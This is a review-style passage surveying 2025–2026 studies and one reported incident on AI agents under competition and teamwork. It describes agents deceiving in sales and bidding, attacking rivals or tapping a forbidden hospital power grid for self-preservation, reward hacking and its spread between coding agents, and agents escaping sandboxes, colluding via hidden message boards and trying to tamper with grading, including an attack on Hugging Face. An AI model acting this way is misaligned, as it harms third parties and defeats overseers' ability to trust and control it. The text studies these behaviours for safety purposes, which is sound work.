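Later experiments use language models, which can mislead people in words. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the winning message. The other also taught it to predict what the audience thought of both. GPT-4o then checked the messages for five kinds of harmful content.

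The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after training by the second method.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist election message | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Election disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Post encouraging harm | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
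| Social media disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

The rate rose in nine of the ten pairs, and the other training method gave the same pattern. After training, one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description never mentioned. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. No rate rose by more than 3.4 percentage points under either method, although some relative increases were large, such as the 189% rise in Qwen's social media disinformation. Llama's social media disinformation fell by more than a quarter, even though its posts won more often.

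Harm also did not rise in proportion to winning. Imitating the winning pitches raised Qwen's share of wins by only 0.08 percentage points, yet its misrepresentation rate rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. The study's abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but these figures come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively.

It isn't clear that rivalry caused these changes. During training, the competing messages came from the same model, and El and Zou compared the trained models only with the untrained ones. A model might have changed in the same way if it had been trained to raise the audience's rating of one message at a time, or trained on its own messages picked at random. The experiment is better evidence about learning from an audience that can't check the facts than about having a competitor.

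Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. This suggests that what persuaded the simulated audience also works on humans, but it doesn't show that the misleading pitches were the ones that persuaded them.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had two language-model agents bid against each other for a contract in each of 50 scenarios. Each agent had a private description of its true abilities, and the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said. GPT-4o also acted as an auditor that could read the private descriptions and count false claims. The six models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max.

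In the simplest version, each agent submitted one bid without seeing its rival's, and its instructions said nothing about deception. The agents made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions, depending on the model. Each agent then studied the record of a session and rewrote its own instructions once. Afterwards, the agents made false claims in 90–98% of sessions, and the share of their turns containing falsehoods rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. Their chance of winning rose from 2–10% to 20–48%.

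Ying and colleagues conclude that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that honest agents could not displace a population of deceivers, but a single rewrite can't establish that. Most of the deception was present before the agents had learned anything from competing. The experiment has no version in which a supplier bids alone, so the models may exaggerate whenever they write a sales pitch, whether or not they have rivals.

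Other results cast doubt on whether lying caused the wins. Explicitly permitting agents to deceive made their initial bids more deceptive but not much more successful. When the experimenters asked agents to revise their instructions in favour of honesty, Gemini won every contract, and the proportion of its turns containing falsehoods fell. But its deceptive claims rose to more than 5 per session, compared with about 3.7 after an unguided revision. Ying and colleagues interpret this rise as more intense rhetoric, but they define the measure as a count of false claims, so the honesty-guided agents may not have been very honest.

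There is some evidence that deceptive strategies carry over to new situations better than honest ones. Gemini and Qwen won every contract in nine other scenarios after a revision that encouraged deception in one scenario, while Qwen won 67% after a revision guided by honesty.

### Telling agents that the loser will be removed

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) put Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, four leading models of the time, into a group discussion. In the prompt for the competitive version, they described the discussion as a zero-sum game with one winner and warned that the loser would "be removed from the platform". They also told the models that completing the task was their first priority. For comparison, the same models held an ordinary group debate without the threat.

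A language model scored each answer for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated claims and personal attacks. The combined score rose from 0.27 to 1.18 for the agents' persuasive essays, from 0.25 to 1.15 for open-ended research questions, and only from 0.07 to 0.19 for search problems with a definite answer. The factual accuracy of the essays fell from 0.50 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the proportion of correct search answers fell from 24% to 20%.

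Agents had peers in both versions, so the comparison measures the effect of the prompt, not the effect of having peers. The prompt combines a rival with a threat of removal. To separate the two, an experimenter could tell a lone agent that it would be removed if its work was poor, or tell a group that there would be one winner and no penalty for losing. The scores mostly measure boasting and tone, which are quite different from cheating, although the loss of factual accuracy matters more.

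Having more rivals didn't make the agents more combative. The score was lower in groups of ten than in groups of four on all three tasks, for example 0.92 instead of 1.18 on the essays. The larger groups included six additional models, some of them milder, which may explain the difference.

Changing the feedback had a large effect. A judge that commented on the quality of each proposal lowered the essay score from 1.18 to 0.71 and raised factual accuracy to 0.36. But agents with this kind of judge solved only 10% of the search problems. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the agents converge too early and discouraged the guesses that hard searches need. A judge that favoured particular agents regardless of their work led to more flattery. When the agents themselves voted, they were less combative overall, but they voted against others to save themselves more often as the rounds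 went on.

We also can't rely on the agents' own explanations of their behaviour. The experimenters showed each agent the record of the debate and asked it to explain how it had behaved, once after telling it that it had won and once after telling it that it had lost. o3 blamed the rules for its excessive competitiveness 7% of the time when told it had won and 86% of the time when told it had lost.

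### Competing for scarce resources

Agents that run out of something they need have a reason to take it from others. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language models on a grid adapted from Sugarscape, a classic model of artificial societies. Each agent spends energy at every step, dies when it runs out, and can share energy or kill a neighbour to take the neighbour's energy. In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no other source of energy. Standing still uses 1 unit per step, so killing the neighbour at once could roughly double an agent's remaining life.

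GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and each of the two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. All the rates are multiples of a sixth, so each may be based on as few as six trials.

The prompt never told the agents to survive, but it strongly hinted at it by saying that they would "die" at zero energy and could "attack and kill" others to take their energy. Replacing "attack and kill" with milder wording made little difference in preliminary tests. But adding one sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game", cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero. Masumori and Ikegami take the drop for GPT-4o as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a real survival instinct. It could equally mean that the original prompt left it unclear what kind of story the model was in.

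The experimenters also ran a test without rivals, in which they ordered a single agent to fetch treasure and warned it that the route crossed a lethal poison zone. This lets us check whether the models that protected themselves when alone were also the ones that attacked.

| Model | Attacked neighbour | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed order to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
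| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |

The models that avoided danger mostly weren't the ones that attacked. GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to cross the poison, though they always fetched the treasure when the path was safe, and neither ever attacked. Gemini 2.5 Pro always crossed the poison but attacked its neighbour half the time. So a survival instinct alone can't explain the attacks. The table also shows that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, which is evidence against Masumori and Ikegami's claim that larger models are more aggressive.

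Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, gave agents survival as an explicit goal. Four copies of one model each had to last 13 turns, using 1 unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery, pass power to one another, or tap a forbidden grid for 10 units at a time. Mohammadi and Yavari warned them in the prompt that the grid supplied hospitals and homes and that tapping it would harm people. In the scarcest setting, all four could survive if each took 2.5 units from the battery.

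Across 570 runs with 11 models, scarcity made nearly half the models use the forbidden grid substantially more. Others, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, hardly ever used it. The agents almost never gave each other power.

The need for power can't explain the most extreme behaviour. Some groups tapped the grid up to 36 times in a game, even when each agent began with enough power to survive. Thirty-six taps supply 360 units of power, but four agents use only 52 in the whole game. Rivalry isn't an obvious explanation either, because an agent that takes power from the hospitals leaves more in the battery for the others. Mohammadi and Yavari varied the supply but always used four agents. A single agent that was short of power and had orders to survive might have tapped the grid just as often.

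Instructions about values can change behaviour when rivalry and scarcity stay the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents who worked in three factories and could explore, give each other resources or attack. A factory with n workers ran at an efficiency of

1/(1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6)))

and the three factories had a combined capacity of 25 units a day. With the workers spread evenly, they produced about 17 units, while the community needed about 25. Some agents were therefore bound to run short, whatever their values.

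The experimenters used prompts to strengthen or weaken each of ten human values from a well-known psychological theory. Across the runs, strengthening the value "power" correlated at 0.87 with both betrayal and deception, while weakening it correlated at −0.87 with betrayal and −0.97 with deception. In one exchange, an agent demanded resources from another and attacked as soon as the other refused. Yet strengthening power also correlated at 0.67 with cooperation, perhaps because agents that seek power need allies.

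GPT-5 identified these behaviours in the records, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it may share biases with the agents it judged. Still, changing the instructions made a large difference even when the number of rivals and the shortage stayed the same. So when a prompt both introduces rivals and tells agents to win or survive, we can't assume that the rivals caused the agents' behaviour.

### Changing what the market pays for

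In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by telling the agents nothing about the competition. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their system prompts, answered the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. Every agent began with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by a new one with a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents had no memory and received no feedback.

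In one market, agents were fined 500 for each wrong answer. In another, wrong answers carried no fine, but agents were charged 1 unit for every token (a short piece of text) they produced. Losses in the two markets were about equal at the start. After its payment, an agent that was right 37% of the time could expect to lose 215 per round in the first market, and an agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 in the second. A neutral condition had no money, and two randomly chosen agents were replaced each round.

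| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The charge per token sharply reduced accuracy, and there was no penalty for wrong answers. Claude answers arithmetic problems better when it writes out the steps, so selecting for prompts that saved tokens also selected for prompts that produced wrong answers. One surviving prompt began, "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single original prompt. Selection was still under way at that point, because an agent using 160 tokens still lost 60 units per round.

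The agents collected payment for useless answers, which looks like reward hacking from the outside, but none of them knew how the market paid or was trying to exploit it. The habit spread because successful prompts were copied. The agents didn't pick it up from teammates or agree on it, as they can with prices.

The neutral condition matters because simply rewording the prompts seemed to make answers longer and more accurate, though that trend wasn't statistically significant. Compared with the neutral condition, final accuracy was significantly higher in the market with fines and significantly lower in the market with token charges. Pilgrim and colleagues can therefore attribute both differences to selection, but not to rivalry in the ordinary sense, because one agent's success never reduced another's balance. Repeatedly rewording a single agent's prompt and keeping the more profitable version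 might produce the same result.

Competitive selection also made agents do their task better in the market with fines. Hudson's forecasting networks are a more direct example, since rewarding them for outperforming a rival reduced their steering compared with ordinary training. In both experiments, competition helped when the score rewarded the quality the designers wanted.

Different models can also respond differently to the same competition. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, in which agents repeatedly chose how much to donate to one another. The more successful half survived each generation and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o. The experiment had no neutral condition, however, so the changes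 may partly reflect how each model tends to rewrite strategies, regardless of whether they succeed.

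## Does working together spread reward hacking?

Agents that cooperate can also change how often they cheat. Coding agents on a team read each other's code, keep shared notes and follow each other's plans, so a trick one agent learned in training can reach agents that never trained on it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta and Duke University tested this by pairing agents that had learned to cheat with agents that hadn't (*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, 2026).

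### Training an agent to cheat

Hu and colleagues needed agents that had learned to cheat through training, rather than agents told to cheat. They used 1,461 hard problems from programming competitions for training and 163 for the later tests. A program checked each solution against up to ten test cases. This checker was leaky, meaning an agent could get it to report a pass without solving the problem.

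Four small open models first trained on about 47,000 invented documents that mentioned three known tricks for cheating such a test and described them as misaligned behaviour. After ordinary training in following instructions, they went through 500 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewarded them mainly for passing the leaky test. All four learned to cheat, although their prompt at this stage didn't mention cheating.

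Two of them, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and the other on Gemma-3-12B, became the "source" agents. The Qwen source usually spread its habit more effectively. In its written reasoning, it hid or disguised the trick in about 30% of its hacks, while the Gemma source did so in all of its own.

Hu and colleagues counted a solution as a confirmed hack only if it passed the leaky test, failed a stricter test that blocked all three tricks, and contained code that a detector recognized as one of them. The strict test and the detector were both needed, because a solution can fail the strict test for unrelated reasons, and a trick in the code may have no effect on the result. They checked 400 confirmed hacks by hand and found no false alarms. The count leaves out other ways of cheating, so the true rates may be higher.

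### How far the cheating spread

The researchers then exposed fourteen "clean" models, which had not had this training, to the sources' work. In the simplest test, a clean model saw three, five or ten of a source's solutions to other problems, with a note that each had passed the automated tests. It then had one attempt at a new problem. In the shared-memory test, the source and the clean model solved the same problems over 12 rounds and could consult a record of all their earlier solutions and results. In the planning test, the source wrote a plan in ordinary language, and the clean model had up to 16 attempts to turn it into code. The source revised the plan after each failure.

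The table shows results for the Qwen source and some of the clean models. The first two columns give the percentage of solutions that were confirmed hacks. The last column gives the percentage of problems on which at least one attempt was a confirmed hack, so it isn't directly comparable with the first two.

| Clean model | Ten code examples | Shared memory | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 28.7 | 10.4 |
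| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7 | 4.3 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.0 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 16.0 | 24.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 11.1 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | Not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.9 |

A model that rarely copies hacks from code may still hack when instructed to. Llama-3.3-70B never copied a hack from the Qwen source's code, but it produced one on 40.9% of problems when given a plan that spelled out what to do. About 72% of the Qwen source's plans contained instructions to cheat, nearly always explicit ones, and the coder was instructed to implement the plan. Some of the hacking that spread through plans was therefore the result of coders following instructions. With plans from a clean version of the same Qwen model, no coder hacked on more than 1.0% of problems.

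GPT-5.5 can clearly write such code, so its 0.4% looks more like restraint. But it had only one attempt in that test. When Hu and colleagues let models revise failed solutions after seeing the error messages, GPT-5.5 produced a hack on 24.9% of the problems it had failed at first. That figure excludes the problems it passed on the first attempt, so its hacking rate across all problems would be lower. This test had no version with clean examples, so some of GPT-5.5's hacks might have come from the pressure to pass. But the other models rarely hacked under similar pressure when their plans were clean, which suggests that the examples mattered.

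Source models that had only read the documents, or had only gone through reinforcement learning, spread almost no reward hacking. No clean model had a hacking rate above 2.1% after seeing their code.

### When hacks multiply

In another experiment, the first clean agent learned from the source's solutions, the next learned from the first agent's solutions, and so on through six copies of one model. Each agent received only solutions that had passed the leaky test, including any hacks. Across all problems, hacks generally became rarer along the chain. But on hard problems, which the model solved honestly in at most half of its single attempts, hacks persisted in several chains and became more common in some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains.

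Hu and colleagues explain the difference with a propagation factor, R, the number by which a small share of hacks is multiplied from one agent to the next:

R = k × θ / u

Here k is the number of examples an agent sees, θ is the chance that it writes a hack when exactly one of them is a hack, and u is its honest success rate when none of them is. (Strictly, u includes any pass that isn't a confirmed hack.)

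Suppose that k is 5, θ is 0.04, and 1% of the solutions in circulation are hacks. In 10,000 attempts, about 500 agents will see a hack among their five examples, and 4% of those agents, or 20, will write a new one. If the agents solve half of the problems honestly, they produce about 5,000 honest solutions, and the share of hacks that the next agents can see falls to 0.4%. R is 5 × 0.04/0.5 = 0.4, and the hacks die out. If the problems are so hard that the agents solve only a tenth of them honestly, they produce about 1,000 honest solutions, and the same 20 hacks make up 2%. R is now 2, so the share of hacks roughly doubles each round while it remains small.

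Hacks can therefore spread on hard tasks even when agents are no more willing to cheat on them, because agents produce fewer honest solutions and hacks make up a larger share of all solutions. More capable agents produce more honest solutions, which lowers R, but they may also be better at reproducing the hack, which raises θ.

The formula assumes that agents never hack without an example and that they see a random sample of earlier solutions. It also describes only the early stage, when hacks are rare. A model that ignores one hacked example may copy the hack when it sees four, so hacking could keep spreading once it is common, even if R is below 1.

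For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, R was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacked example included comments justifying the trick, and below 1 when it didn't. The justifications became more common and more persuasive along the chain, and the later agents also worked the trick into otherwise normal code. Qwen3-235B hacked 87.1% of the time when given ten examples from the last agent in one of these chains, compared with 15.6% when given ten examples from the Gemma source that had started the chain.

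Hu and colleagues also tested dilution directly by adding honest solutions to those produced by Gemini 3.1 Pro's agents. From their measurements, they predicted that hacks would begin to die out when the added solutions made up about 53% of the candidates. The hacks multiplied with no added solutions, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53%. At 69%, all three chains had stopped passing on hacks by the third agent. This is good evidence that the formula explains why hard tasks matter, at least for one model and one kind of hack.

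### Who gets the work and whose answer survives

Cheating can also affect a team whose other members never copy it. Hu and colleagues had a coordinating model assign each problem to one of four coders, based on the coders' earlier solutions and pass records on the leaky test. Several coordinators chose the cheating coder more often than they chose a clean version of the same model in its place, even when the researchers hid the coders' sizes and running costs. A coder that cheats looks more reliable than it is, so it gets more work without seeking it. If the team shares solutions, the other coders also see more hacks as a result.

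Teams sometimes have several agents attempt the same problem and then ask another model to merge the results. The researchers gave the merging model one candidate solution from a source agent and three from clean agents, along with each candidate's result on the leaky test. When at least one clean candidate had also passed, the final answer was a hack less than 1% of the time. When only the source's candidate had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a hack 23.1% of the time with the Qwen source and 42.7% with the Gemma source. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 34.5% and 12.8%. Many of the other models delivered no hacks. The risk is again greatest on hard problems, because honest candidates are most likely to fail there.

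### A higher tendency with the same incentive

Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks in 84.9% of its solutions. The source's code made the model more likely to cheat without changing its incentives. The leaky test was just as easy to cheat before the model saw the examples, and the model was not in training, so it earned no reward either way. Theorems about optimal policies can't predict an effect like this.

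Copying also doesn't show that a model is pursuing a high score, because a model that simply follows its team's habits would copy a successful hack too. Varying what the team appears to approve of can help separate these two explanations. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade getting round the test, but agents could fail it or report it. In the team versions, they could also open a record of their teammates' submissions.

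A single accepted cheat in the record raised Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96% and that of GPT-4.1, an older model, from 9% to 86%. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate, Luna's rate fell to 68%. The code in the record was the same, so approval accounts for that difference. But about two-thirds of the agents still copied the penalized cheat. Vaid suggests that the record also gave them a method, since the teammate's code was the only passing code they could see.

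The evidence is mixed on whether an example of cheating has more influence when it comes from a teammate. In one experiment, showing agents working alone a cheat that worked, without naming an author, raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and crediting it to an accepted teammate made no further difference. In another, all 84 agents copied a cheat attributed in the record to a teammate, compared with 72 of 84 when the same cheat was attributed to the agent's own earlier attempt.

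The effect also fades when the conversation ends. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, they cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. But if developers trained a model on this work using the same faulty test, the copied cheats would earn reward, which could make a temporary habit permanent. Vaid leaves open whether that would happen.

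### Company without a bad example

Simply belonging to a team seems to matter little. Vaid found that 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, compared with 7% of agents working alone, but this difference was caused by a sentence in the teams' instructions. The sentence said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents that received it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in only 4 of 68.

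*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) reports a similar result with other models. On impossible coding tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 77.5% of the time alone and 78.3% with a silent teammate. Kimi K3 cheated 75.0% of the time alone and 83.3% with a silent teammate. The results for models working alone came from an earlier experiment with slightly stronger pressure, so small differences don't mean much.

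Dividing up the work may affect agents' behavior more than the mere presence of other agents. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams with single agents on 12 tasks set in a consultancy and a software company. The teams were better at achieving the business goals but worse at following ethical guidelines. Shen and colleagues attribute the worse ethics partly to agents that worked on narrow pieces of a task and dropped the constraints that applied to the whole, and partly to well-behaved agents that failed to correct the others. A team can therefore behave worse than its members would alone, even if none of them copies a hack.

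### Teammates who cheat and teammates who don't

The main experiment by Ozer and colleagues varied only what one teammate said. Each of 420 teams had three copies of one model and a fourth member that followed a script. In some teams, the scripted member said that it had cheated and that everyone did. In others, it said that it had left the impossible test failing and explained why in its report. In the rest, it said nothing. The table gives the percentage of agents that cheated.

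| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3 | 45.0 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3 | 73.3 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All models | 62.9 | 55.7 | 66.2 |

The honest teammate had a larger effect than the cheating one, perhaps because reward hacking rates were already too high to rise much. DeepSeek alone accounts for two-thirds of the drop with the honest teammate. The teammate had no chance to influence several models. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the teammate's message, and in 86% of cases its code already passed the impossible test before the teammate sent the message.

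Cheating agents also sometimes adopted their teammate's excuse. After hearing from a cheating teammate, 13.7% of them described cheating as normal practice, often as the team's norm, compared with 3.4% when they heard nothing. The two Claude models, by contrast, told the user about the cheating teammate in 87–97% of their reports.

An honest example may work less well in a mixed team. In 60 further teams with models from three companies, 65.0% of agents cheated with an honest teammate and 60.0% with a silent one, but this part of the experiment was too small to be conclusive.

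Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, found no sign that a peer's example spread cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash worked on seven software repairs, each of which combined a real bug with a protected test that no correct repair could satisfy. Some prompts included a report that another agent had edited the protected test and had either gone unpunished or had its edit blocked and reversed. The models never edited the test in the 104 runs with such a report or the 46 without one. A forged message claiming that a human had authorized the edit led to three edits in 52 runs. Sol made two, and Gemini made one but undid it on the next turn.

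Sol's perfect record with peers here and its 100% cheating rate in the table come from studies that measured cheating differently and put agents under very different pressure. Zhang counted only edits to the protected test, while Ozer and colleagues counted any way of passing the impossible one. Ozer's agents read that they had already failed three times and that the task required every test to pass, whereas Zhang told agents that the tests were contradictory. In most runs, Zhang also explicitly warned them not to treat a peer's behaviour as permission. Zhang's result shows that some models can ignore a bad example under clear rules, but with two to seven runs for each combination of model and conditions, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

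Zhang also had three agents work on the same repair and share a message board. The agents usually checked a teammate's claim before acting on it, and Claude Fable often told the others what not to do. Teams with one of each model recognized the contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for teams of three Sols, a difference that could be due to chance. None of these teams included a planted cheater, so the runs don't show whether an honest agent would have stopped one.

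### Review and warnings

A team can also check work before it spreads. Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of review on coders following the Qwen source's plans. In self-review, the coder had to check whether its solution really solved the problem and rewrite it if not. This lowered the hacking rate for every coder tested, but most still produced some hacks.

A separate verifier did better, blocking most hacks when its only role was to decide whether to release a finished solution. When the coder and planner could also revise their work after a rejection, every verifier reduced the share of problems that ended with a hack, and several brought it to zero or nearly zero. But these strict verifiers also rejected some genuine solutions. Telling verifiers that a solution had passed all the tests made most of them more likely to accept a hack, so a leaky test can mislead the verifier as well as the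 coder.

Rejecting honest work also makes it easier for hacks to spread when agents learn from what the verifier accepts. Hu and colleagues show that verification multiplies R by the acceptance rate for hacks divided by the acceptance rate for other passing solutions. In the hard-task example above, R was 2. A verifier that accepts 10% of hacks and 80% of honest solutions reduces R to 0.25, and the hacks die out. If it still accepts 10% of hacks but only 15% of honest solutions, R is 1.33 and the hacks keep spreading, because the verifier has removed most of the honest work that would have diluted them.

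This calculation assumes that later agents never see rejected work. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected ones stayed in the record with a label. Of the 172 agents that then read the record, 59 cheated. Vaid did not test whether deleting the rejected cheats would have prevented this cheating.

Early warnings from honest teammates can greatly reduce cheating. In teams whose record contained one cheat with no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 of 80 after one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and to 2 of 80 after two warnings. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

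Warnings also slowed the spread in larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, despite the planted cheater.

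Such restraint depends on some agent choosing to object. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

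## What OpenAI's agents did once they found each other

OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, but hundreds of them found one another before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The incident wasn't an experiment, so it has no control group. But the agents worked for days on real networks, and their main aim in the attack was to find a way to trick or tamper with their own scoring.

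The agents were taking ExploitGym, a security test. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. They were told that any other method would fail. Some tasks may be impossible, because the specified flaw doesn't lead to the flag. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

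### From the first note to the attack

OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages since May, in a store of software packages that many of them shared.

- May 12: During a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own.
- May 26: Agents reached the internet without permission, partly by using information from the notes. At about this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and going online.
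- June 26–27: Agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store. Security staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it didn't need to stop.
- July 4–7: Heavy traffic from the agents knocked the store out. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests.
- July 8: Agents in the new tests built new message boards.
- July 11–13: Agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories.
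- July 19–21: An alert about agents inside OpenAI's own infrastructure led the company to connect its models to the attack, which it then disclosed.

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety research organizations, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and July 13. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

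### What the agents did before they met

The agents began cheating before they made contact. They usually found the board because their tasks were impossible and they were already searching the store for a way to cheat. The agent that started the main board had been probing the store for leaked information for hours, and it posted its first message, a request for ideas, only after concluding that its task was impossible.

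OpenAI found similar behaviour in training, in agents that were apparently working alone. On May 8, an agent whose task depended on files it couldn't open tried to break out to the internet. On May 13, another used a stranger's access token to look for a missing file on Hugging Face. A third was supposed to recreate a hidden program, but copied the original and submitted that instead.

Impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so each was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. An agent with an impossible task earns nothing from honest work, so even a small chance of cheating successfully is worth taking. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes the same pattern in several incidents that year, in which an agent found the permitted route to its goal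 blocked and substituted one of its own. Agents were also more likely to use the board when they had more time to reason.

Agents can also get into real systems without any reported help from other agents. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the OpenAI case with incidents involving Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini. The Claude and Gemini test environments were connected to the internet by mistake, so the models didn't have to break out before they entered real organizations' systems while working on simulated targets. Some mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. An Anthropic research model stopped when it recognized that its target was real, and Google said Gemini stopped in all three of its cases.

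### What contact added

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One newcomer wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Within the first hour, one agent suggested a way to calculate the flag for any task, and another soon confirmed that it worked.

The agents now had a complete cheat, but they didn't trust it. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed an AI scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They therefore moved from reward hacking to attempting reward tampering. Hundreds of them worked on replacing the target software with easier versions, falsifying their transcripts or interfering with the grading.

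OpenAI wasn't using a scorer of that kind. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, any agent could have earned full marks by submitting the calculated flag. The later projects, including the attack on Hugging Face, were largely attempts to bypass a check that didn't exist. A lone agent could have drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same paper, but the agents on the board reinforced it by warning newcomers not to look at their own flags.

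Contact also made new kinds of tampering possible. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't find out on its own how it was scored. With the board, it could leave behind a script that sent information about the scorer to agents still running. One of these scripts revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached several of the group's milestones alone. But they say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

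Leaving such a script could ruin an agent's own score and didn't benefit it. Some agents volunteered anyway, and others gave in to pressure. One still had a very large budget but decided, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agreed to try something that might crash its run, and never posted again.

The agents that organized these experiments looked for volunteers whose runs were nearly over, although the theory of collusion predicts that cooperation will fail when the end is known. The volunteers often had little to lose, because they had already seen their flags and expected to be disqualified. The agent that first proposed the scripts removed its own shortly before submitting, because it had decided that the risk to its score was too high. The investigators noticed no free-riding and only a few explicit trades.

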